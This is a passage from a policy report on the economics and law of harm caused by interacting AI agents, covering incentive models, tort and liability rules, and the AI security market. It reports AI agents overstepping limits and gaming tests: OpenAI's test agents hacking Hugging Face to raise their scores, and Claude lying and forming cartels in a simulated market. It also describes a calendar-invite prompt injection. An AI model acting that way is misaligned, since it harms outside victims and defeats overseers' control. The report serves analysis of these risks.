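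In the model, every firm is also connected to every other. Kunreuther and Heal noted that a fire in a block of flats usually threatens only the nearby flats, so each resident has more reason to install a sprinkler. An agent that deals with ten regular suppliers is in a similar position, even if the ecosystem contains millions of agents.

Finally, the model assumes that protection does nothing against infected partners. That fit most airlines at the time, since only El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines. Some agents can do similar screening by treating a partner's messages with as much suspicion as a stranger's. Protection then works more like a vaccine, and the incentive reverses, so each firm needs it less as more of the others have it. In that case, Kunreuther and Heal expect some people to get vaccinated and others to rely on them, so neither complete neglect nor complete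 protection is stable.

The model is therefore most worrying for agents that must trust their partners, such as those that share a database or act on each other's instructions without checking them separately. When an agent can work without trusting others, self-interest provides more protection, though still less than the group would want.

### Who would pay for a study that everyone can use?

Research into how agents interact is a public good if the results are published. Suppose a study would cost 10 and save each of 20 firms 3. The firms would save 60 in total, yet any firm that paid for the study alone would lose 7. Four firms could split the cost and gain 0.5 each, but each would rather be one of the 16 that got the results free.

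Market concentration might solve this problem. If six of the 20 firms buy their AI from the same provider, and the provider can raise its prices by the amount the study saves them, it will collect 18 and fund the study. This resembles the real market, which three foundation model providers dominate. A provider also knows more about its models than its customers do and can change all of its customers' agents at once. Concentration may therefore solve the problem for cheap studies that benefit the provider's own customers.

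It fails for more expensive studies. A study costing 30 would be worth twice its price to the 20 firms, but a provider that could collect only 18 would turn it down. The provider could attract customers by keeping the results from its rivals, but some remedies for interaction between agents work only if rivals use them too. If 30% of purchasing agents stopped ordering early in a shortage, the other 70% could still empty the warehouses.

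The provider may not collect the full 18 either. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. When the model makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then pay for further safety training before they compete for customers.

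Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to spend on safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. Its safety work benefits every customer, so the return grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, it may do so much of this work that the agencies do none. To this extent, Tsoy's model supports the case for concentration.

But the provider gets only part of what it saves the agencies, because they bargain over the fee. If an agency pays a subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider keeps half the saving and invests roughly as if it had half as many customers. In the earlier example, it would collect 9 instead of 18, so it would not fund a study costing 10. The agencies might gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

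Competing agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a safer service lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. Competition in this model therefore favours safety work whose benefits one company can keep. The amount of work that helps everyone depends on how much the provider can charge for it.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that accidents don't spread from one company's agent to another's, and the main model has only one provider. These assumptions favour the objection, since the companies that pay for accidents are the provider's own customers. A provider can't charge anyone for preventing harm to people outside its customer base.

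In a more concentrated market, a provider could collect payment from a larger share of the market, and a monopolist could in principle collect from all of it. This would give the provider a stronger reason to study accidents that involve many firms. But more agents would also share the same weaknesses and depend on the same company, which would make some of those accidents larger.

### Racing and shared catastrophe

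Having fewer providers might also reduce the pressure to hurry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

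Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when companies deploy their systems, because it reduces every company's payoff equally and so cancels out of the decision.

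Competition discourages companies from working on shared safety problems. A company that moves an engineer from product development to studying other companies' agents pays the salary and also falls slightly behind. Its rivals can use what the engineer discovers while keeping their own engineers on product development. However, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, the others should slow down too. They suggest that some AI companies ask for regulation partly because common rules would relieve the pressure to cut corners.

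Even so, economic theory does not clearly favour fewer companies. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competitors who push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which none of them may survive. The danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the group less reckless. Six competitors are therefore less dangerous than three in this model, but more dangerous in the later one, to which Polborn also contributed. Which result applies depends on how speed, risk and reward are related, and for AI nobody has measured these well enough to choose between the models.

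The effect of money on safety is also uncertain. In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. But once there are so many firms that AGI is a bad bet for them, more resources make the outcome less safe.

### Research that takes too long to pay

The economic models assume that incentives influence what companies research, and there is good evidence for this from medicine. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied why drug companies develop many more treatments for late-stage cancer than for early-stage cancer. A company usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which can be quick with very ill patients but may take ten years or more with healthier ones. The patent usually starts near the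 beginning of the process, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition.

The pattern alone proves little, because early-stage cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients with deadly cancers might want new drugs more. Budish and colleagues therefore compared cancers whose trials differed in length for a reason other than how long patients survive. In leukaemia and lymphoma, researchers can often use blood cell counts to judge whether a drug works, without waiting for survival data, so trials for the less deadly forms need not take longer than trials for the deadlier ones.

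If long trials discourage research, patients with the less deadly blood cancers should have benefited more from new treatments than patients with other cancers of similar severity, and they did. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were mostly among the deadliest. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) estimates that the missing drugs would have been worth tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone. Blood cancers may differ from other cancers in ways that also affected survival, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is much stronger than a count of neglected projects.

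A drug company can at least patent its discovery and charge the patients who benefit. A company that learns how to prevent shortages among other people's agents can't charge for the benefit in the same way, so it has even less reason to do the research. Impatience alone can't explain the neglect of multi-agent safety, because a simulated market can produce results in weeks and AI companies are clearly willing to wait for some rewards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A more plausible explanation is that companies are reluctant to wait for returns unless they expect to keep most of them.

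The blood counts also suggest a practical remedy. If a laboratory test reliably predicted how a population of agents would behave in a real market, a company could learn whether its precautions worked without waiting for years of deployment, and it could show customers the result. But someone would first have to establish that the test was reliable, and that work would itself be a public good.

### Forces that push the other way

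Companies sometimes pay for safety that benefits strangers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several reasons. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy another. An accident can damage a company's reputation, and a bad enough one can bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good reason to avoid these outcomes.

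Sometimes a customer's self-interest also protects other people. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Buyers want working brakes for their own safety, but those brakes also protect pedestrians. Similarly, an agent that refuses malicious messages protects both its buyer and others. With the purchasing agents, however, a manufacturer's wish to get its parts first is what harms the others. Reputation is also a weak protection here, because buyers find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is.

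The people who run, work for and invest in a company may care about strangers for their own sake. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described a company that cares only about profit as a kind of worst case. They found this an implausible picture of real companies, and warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could help to make them that way. Some evidence supports their view. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, when most such measures were voluntary.

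Those plans are weak evidence of motive, because they could also serve the companies' interests by reassuring customers or forestalling stricter laws. They also mainly cover a company's own models. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can urge the company to delay its release. But if the worry is how that model's agents will behave among a million others, the employee has no comparable decision to argue for unless someone has already done research that indicates what the company should change.

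The race may also be less intense than the models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that the second company into a market can learn from the first one's mistakes, use its research and wait until the regulations are clearer. If such advantages are large in AI, a company loses less by taking its time. They also argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates and lose little if a rival cheats. A joint test of how different companies' agents interact could meet the last condition if the companies shared only the results, not their models.

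Customers' demand for agents that work well together is probably the most dependable of these forces, because companies can charge for meeting it. It gives rivals a reason to agree on common formats and on ways for agents to identify themselves, which can also make fraud easier to prevent.

The history of the internet suggests that companies are more likely to adopt a shared precaution if it benefits them before others adopt it. Anderson and Moore compared security protocols that had spread widely by 2006 with others that had not. SSH, which lets people log in securely to a distant computer, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic across a network, succeeded because a company could benefit from using them internally even if no other company did. More secure versions of the internet's address and routing systems struggled because they were of little use until many organisations had adopted them.

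A system for verifying agents' identities could follow the successful route, with a company first using it to track its own agents and later extending it to its suppliers' agents. A rule that made purchasing agents order less during a shortage would be much harder to introduce, because the first manufacturer to adopt it would benefit only once most of its competitors did too.

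## Who pays when harm comes from many companies' agents?

A company that had to pay for all the harm its agents did to strangers would have good reason to prevent it. Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, lets victims demand that payment. A claimant usually must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it was at fault or supplied a defective product, that the fault or defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The liability gap is the part of a harm that the law does not, in practice, make those who caused it pay for.

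### The claimant's four hurdles

Suppose a small maker of hospital beds uses no agents, but has to stop work for three weeks because other manufacturers' purchasing agents have bought up a component it needs. If it sued those manufacturers, it would have trouble showing that they owed it a duty. People must take care not to injure passers-by, but a manufacturer has no general duty to leave enough parts for other buyers. The bed maker might have a stronger claim against the software company that sold the agents, because that company could foresee that thousands of copies would react to the same news in the same way.

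Fault is no easier to show. A sensible human purchasing manager would also order early in a shortage, and an agent that held back would serve its owner worse. An expert who examined one agent might find nothing wrong with it, because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. The bed maker would therefore have to argue that a reasonable company would have tested its agent alongside other agents before selling it.

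Few companies publish such tests. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, found only two examples in developers' reports on their models: some basic tests of one Anthropic model, and a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. A defendant could cite this as evidence that it followed normal practice, but judges don't always accept that argument. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. But radios were cheap and plainly worked, whereas nobody yet has a test that reliably predicts how an agent will affect a real market.

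Neglecting multi-agent research thus protects companies in court. A company that does the research may even create evidence against itself. After a certain kind of training, Anthropic's model Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in the simulated market. Anthropic dropped that training for a later model, and the behaviour disappeared. If a company saw such a result and sold the agent anyway, a claimant could show that the company knew of the danger.

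Causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If any one manufacturer had held back its orders, the others would still have emptied the warehouses, so each defendant can truthfully say that its own orders made no difference.

### Lost income without physical damage

Even a bed maker that proved all this might recover nothing, because courts in Britain and the United States generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor damaged a power cable and cut off the electricity to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 in profit on four more batches it could have made if the power had stayed on. The bed maker's loss, like the lost profit on those four batches, is purely financial.

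In 2015 gas leaked for months from a storage site near Los Angeles, and thousands of residents moved out. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when their customers left. The court saw no sensible way to limit claims if every business that lost trade could sue. Courts have made exceptions. In 1985 New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue after a railway accident forced it to leave its terminal, because the railway could foresee harm to that particular company.

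Economists can defend the general rule. If hospitals buy from another bed maker during the shortage, that company gains some of what the first one loses, so the harm to society is smaller than the first company's loss. Businesses can also insure their own income. But these arguments are weaker when production stops everywhere. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. Even if courts compensated all the direct damage, most of that loss would remain uncompensated.

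### What contracts change

The bed maker has a contract with its parts supplier, but such contracts often excuse delays outside the supplier's control. A company harmed by its own AI agent has a contract with the provider, whose standard terms commonly exclude lost profits and limit damages to roughly a year's fees. Under such terms, a customer that paid $20,000 and lost $5 million could recover at most $20,000. American courts usually enforce these limits between businesses, although many states make exceptions for gross negligence.

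These terms do not bind people who never agreed to them, so a victim with no contract can still sue the provider. But the terms can determine who ultimately pays. If a deployer has promised to reimburse its provider for claims by others, the cost may fall on a small business that could neither inspect the model nor afford the damages. The provider then has less reason to prevent the harm, even though it may be the company best able to do so.

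### Harm with several possible culprits

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation when an innocent victim would otherwise get no compensation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and Sindell could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The court let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have supplied the pills. A company that had sold 20%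 of the drug would pay 20% of every victim's loss, which over many cases should roughly match the harm its own pills had done. In 1988 the court confirmed that no company had to pay more than its share, so victims would bear the shares of companies that had closed.

Market-share liability may fit AI agents poorly, even though three providers dominate the market for the agents' models. The DES makers sold the same drug, and most courts have refused to apply the rule to products that vary in danger, such as asbestos goods. Agents built on one model may vary in this way too, because they may have different tools and instructions. Market shares also would not help the bed maker much, since purchase records already show how much each company's agents ordered. *Sindell* does not resolve the bed maker's main difficulties, which are fault and the type of loss.

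Joint liability is well suited to harm that many parties cause together. It lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the rest. In *Michie v. Great Lakes Steel* (1974), 37 people in Ontario sued three companies over air pollution from seven plants across the Detroit River. A federal appeals court allowed them to seek the whole amount from each company if the harm could not be divided among the companies. Someone harmed by the agents of thousands of small deployers could likewise seek full damages from a rich provider whose fault had contributed. Many American states have since restricted joint liability. California, for example, kept it for financial losses but not for pain and suffering.

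### When damages exceed a company's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses companies that could cause harm but could not pay the full damages a court might award. These "judgment-proof" companies have no reason to care about the part of the damages that exceeds their assets.

Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.1%. The expected harm falls from $1 billion a year to $100 million, so society saves $900 million, three times the cost. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that. Its expected payments fall from $100 million a year to $10 million, a saving of $90 million, so it does not buy the precaution. If victims can trace the harm to the company only one time in ten, the saving falls to $9 million.

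| Company's assets | Yearly saving if victims always trace the harm | Yearly saving if they trace it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 million | $9 million |
| $33.3 billion | $300 million | $30 million |
| $100 billion or more | $900 million | $90 million |

If victims can always identify the company, it needs about $33 billion in assets before the precaution pays for itself. If they identify it only one time in ten, the precaution doesn't pay for itself however much the company has. For a company able to pay the whole $100 billion, the precaution pays for itself only if the chance of having to pay is at least one in three.

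Multiplying the damages by ten corrects for poor tracing when harms are small, but it does nothing here unless the company has far more than $100 billion, because the company cannot pay the extra damages. Making companies liable only for negligence helps slightly, because a company that buys the precaution then owes nothing if the harm still occurs. For the $10 billion company, this raises the saving from buying the precaution from $90 million to $100 million.

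Dividing liability among companies can weaken their incentive to take precautions, even when all of them can pay. Suppose ten companies' agents could together cause the $100 billion harm, and any one company could reduce the chance of it by buying the same precaution. If a court charged each company a tenth of the damages, a company that bought the precaution would save only $90 million, a tenth of the expected harm it prevented. Market-share liability gives companies the right incentive when each can prevent only the harm from its own products, as with DES, but too little incentive when one company's care would reduce the risk of the whole disaster.

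Shavell also showed that judgment-proof companies do too much of a dangerous activity and buy too little liability insurance, since part of the insurance would cover damages they couldn't have paid anyway. A company can make the problem worse by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets. Insurance could increase the money available to victims, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies.

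### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, seeking data that would raise their test scores, according to a lawsuit described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

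Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, then reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

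Hugging Face thus had to do the work of stopping the attack. It asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help its users build defences. The sum was not an estimate of the damage. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Four days later, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations". They have not announced a settlement.

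In *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) thought Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner, so he may instead have wanted to keep the relationship. But Hugging Face was not small by ordinary standards. Nvidia bought it in September at a valuation of $12.9 billion (Nusca, 2026, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*). Most victims of AI agents would have much less money for a lawsuit.

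In September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. LASST says it can sue because the attack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights the whole public shares. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties linked to what it earned from the risky parts of its business. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself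 from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for a problem other major AI companies share. Anthropic had found three similar cases involving its own AI.

Neither suit asks for damages for Hugging Face. If Hugging Face sued, it would have a stronger case than the bed maker because it could show an intrusion into its own computers. California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of hacked computers claim the cost of checking and repairing them, which largely avoids the rule against claims for purely financial loss. The state also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Knowledge may be the hardest point to prove, because the anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system or causes others to do so, and OpenAI could argue that it knew nothing about its agents'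 attack.

### If nobody knew whose agents they were

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so a court could hold it responsible without deciding which agent did what. Suppose half of them had belonged to a second developer. William Anderson describes agents that justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it, and agents that used one another's discoveries. Each developer could therefore blame the other's agents for its own agents' behavior. Anderson adds that the agents probably had to be cheating already to find the others, so neither developer could easily claim that its own were innocent. If a court found both developers at fault, joint liability would let Hugging Face collect from either.

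Proving fault would require records that the developers hold. Hugging Face had not obtained the agents' records by late July, even though it knew whom to ask. California can subpoena evidence, but it accuses OpenAI of supplying mostly public information and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents. If a state struggles to get evidence from one known developer, a private victim who needs it from several would probably do worse.

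For five days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whom to sue. California lets claimants file a case against unknown defendants and name them later. The state's own complaint lists "Does 1-100" alongside OpenAI. After filing, a victim could use the court's powers to seek records from cloud companies. This can work for a break-in, which leaves traces on computers. It would not help the bed maker, because the thousands of buyers involved are already known and each acted lawfully.

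A reliable way to identify agents' owners would help victims and give companies more incentive to take care. In the worked example, raising the chance of tracing the harm from one in ten to certainty increases every company's saving tenfold. Raising a company's assets from $10 billion to $100 billion would increase its saving by the same amount.

### European law

EU member states must write a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that go on the market after that date in 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

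Several of its rules would help victims of agents from different companies. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that its product was defective if it fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, judges can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and cannot use contract terms to avoid liability. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with a product when they judge whether it is defective. This rule clearly covers agents that one customer connects to each other, but it is less clear whether it covers strangers' agents that interact in a market.

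The Directive's main limitation is that only individuals can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. If agents from two companies destroyed someone's family photographs, that person could sue both companies. The bed maker and Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive.

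A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses too. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

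Businesses must therefore rely on national laws, which differ. French law can compensate purely financial loss, but German negligence law generally does not. The same component shortage could give a French factory a possible claim and leave a German one with none.

### American law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on state law. Courts are still deciding whether to treat AI software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let parts of a product-liability case over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

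Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law is more useful when one company's agent does damage than when many companies are involved, because defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame each other.

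State governments have brought some of the broadest cases. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. Its claims include negligence, strict liability (liability without fault) and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Public nuisance could suit harm from many agents, because a state can ask a court to stop a danger without adding up each victim's loss. But courts disagree about how broadly it applies. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, holding that public nuisance did not cover a company's sale of a lawful product.

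Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move federal law in opposite directions. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let victims bring product-liability claims against AI developers in federal court, and would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developers disclose certain information about those systems. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Neither bill was written for cases like the component shortage, and neither would make it much clearer who caused the bed maker's loss.

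### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or would leave no court to award damages. Weil calls the danger of such a disaster an uninsurable risk. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, he would have the court add punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the company took, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. He also supports compulsory insurance, and strict liability for the most dangerous AI development.

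Suppose the weakness that could cause the $100 billion disaster also causes accidents that cost $50 million each and are ten times as common as the disaster. The company with $10 billion in assets would leave $90 billion of the disaster's damages unpaid. Spreading that amount over ten accidents adds $9 billion in damages to each. If the precaution makes both the accidents and the disaster 90% less likely, it now saves the company about $905 million a year, well above its $300 million cost.

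The result depends on how common the small accidents are. If there were only five for every disaster, the company would owe an extra $18 billion for each, which it could not pay. Tracing accidents to the company also remains a problem. If victims could do so only one time in ten, its saving would fall to about $90 million, and it would again refuse to buy the precaution. Weil's proposal therefore helps more with disasters that one developer could cause than with those that arise among agents run by unrelated companies.

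The attack on Hugging Face resembles the accidents Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but exposed a weakness that might lead to far more. California warns that another loss of control could endanger anything that relies on a computer or the internet. A court following Weil would have to estimate how likely such harm was and how much of the damage OpenAI could not pay for. Those estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so an award based on them could bankrupt a careful company or barely affect a reckless one. Weil's supporters can reply that courts now add nothing for such risks, which amounts to an estimate of zero and is probably less accurate.

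American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be valid. Weil's method would produce a ratio of 180 to 1 in the example above. The Court has allowed judges to consider harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but has forbidden juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Compulsory insurance may not help with these awards, since California does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

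Such damages could also discourage companies from admitting what their agents have done. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. If the admission could have cost it billions of dollars, it would have had a strong reason to stay silent. A legislature could reduce the damages for companies that report accidents promptly, but the reduction would have to be large enough that a company would expect to pay less by reporting than by staying silent with a one-in-ten chance of being found out.

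## What does the AI security industry sell, and what has no buyer?

A company that never expects to pay for harm to strangers may still pay to protect its own computer systems, and security vendors compete to sell that protection. In December 2026 F5, a Seattle vendor, agreed to buy Zenity, a start-up that secures AI agents. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes one prompt injection the companies hope to stop, in which an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation makes an employee's agent expose files and passwords. F5's software sits between the agent and the systems it uses, so it can block the instruction while the agent keeps working.

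### From a danger to a product

The employer would bear most of the loss, so it has good reason to buy this software. It probably has a security department with a budget, and it can install the software on its own systems without asking anyone else to change theirs.

Even a costly danger can go a long time without a proper market. Jonathan Care, an analyst who helped define the fraud-prevention market, gives fraud as an example in an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026). At first, the problem fell between the payments, risk and IT teams, and none of them owned the budget for it. Vendors sold separate tools until customers saw that they had to combine the signals and decide on each transaction as it happened. Care thinks agent security is at a similar stage, and advises founders to show investors "a buyer with a budget line" and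 a measurable result, such as smaller losses or fewer analyst hours.

A founder who wanted to prevent the hypothetical component shortage could not follow this advice. No manufacturer would set aside a budget for restraining its own purchasing agent, because the spending would bring it no measurable benefit.

Existing products also would not detect a problem. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said its software looks for agents that are "deviating from their intent" (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*). It would not flag an agent that orders early in a shortage, because that agent is doing what its owner intended.

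Fraud eventually got a budget, but unlike the manufacturers, the teams that had neglected it all worked for one company, whose managers could see the total loss and assign someone to reduce it.

### What $2.8 billion buys

The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that organisations will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025. It expects them to spend $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner does not break this spending down by who benefits, but that is fairly clear from what most of the products are for.

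| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | Whose loss it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security (protecting the AI applications an organisation runs) | $508 million | $851 million | The buyer's and its customers' |
| AI usage control (limiting which AI tools staff use and what data they share) | $433 million | $749 million | The buyer's |
| AI governance platforms (keeping track of AI systems and checking them against rules) | $275 million | $462 million | The buyer's, including fines |
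| AI gateways (managing traffic between applications and models) | $251 million | $429 million | The buyer's, including the cost of outages |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million | Not specified |

Application security probably helps outsiders the most. If it stops a retailer's agent from accepting a malicious message, the agent can't pass that message to suppliers. Governance platforms could also help outsiders, because companies buy them partly to comply with the law. If a law required companies to test their agents alongside other companies' agents, vendors would have a reason to develop those tests.

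A gateway can protect its customer while increasing a shared risk. Many gateways switch a customer's requests to a second foundation model provider when the first one fails. This is sensible for the customer, but it makes a sudden overload of the second provider more likely.

Almost half of the spending falls under "Other", so these figures can't rule out a product aimed at interactions between companies. But Gartner describes the whole market as software that helps organisations use AI safely, responsibly and within the rules, which suggests the remaining customers are also buying protection for themselves.

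The AI security market is small compared with total AI spending. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that 2026 spending would be $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity and $2.6 trillion on AI overall. According to Software Strategies Blog (2026), which relays Gartner's figures, $48.5 billion of the cybersecurity money is for tools that use AI to defend an organisation, and only $2.8 billion is for protecting the AI itself. That $2.8 billion is about $1.10 for every $1,000 of AI spending, though more than half of the $2.6 trillion is for infrastructure such as data centres.

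The $2.8 billion is also 280 times the $10 million that funders offered in 2026 for research on multi-agent safety. That ratio doesn't measure neglect, because a country may reasonably spend far more on security products than on research. Product sales pay for salespeople, computing, customer support and profit, and customers must keep paying every year. A grant pays for research that everyone can then use without paying again.

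The number of researchers is a somewhat better comparison. Zenity alone has more than 30 threat researchers, according to Otto, while Trout and colleagues guessed that no more than fifty people in the world study emergent multi-agent failures full-time. Even this comparison is rough, because some of the attacks Zenity's staff study may spread between agents.

### Acquisitions and new money

Large vendors have obtained much of their agent security by acquiring start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight acquisitions in the 18 months to autumn 2025. The largest was Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI for $650 million. The eight prices, several of them estimates, total just over $2.5 billion. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted skilled staff and finished products, but above all wanted to avoid being the only big vendor with nothing to say about AI security.

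The acquisitions continued in 2026. In June, SailPoint, which manages access to companies' systems, bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). In July, the data security company Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). In November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported combined price of $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

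Later that month CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Most of that price is for an established network security business, but agents were part of the reason for the deal. CrowdStrike's software watches what an agent does on a device, and Zscaler's controls what the agent can reach over the network (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*).

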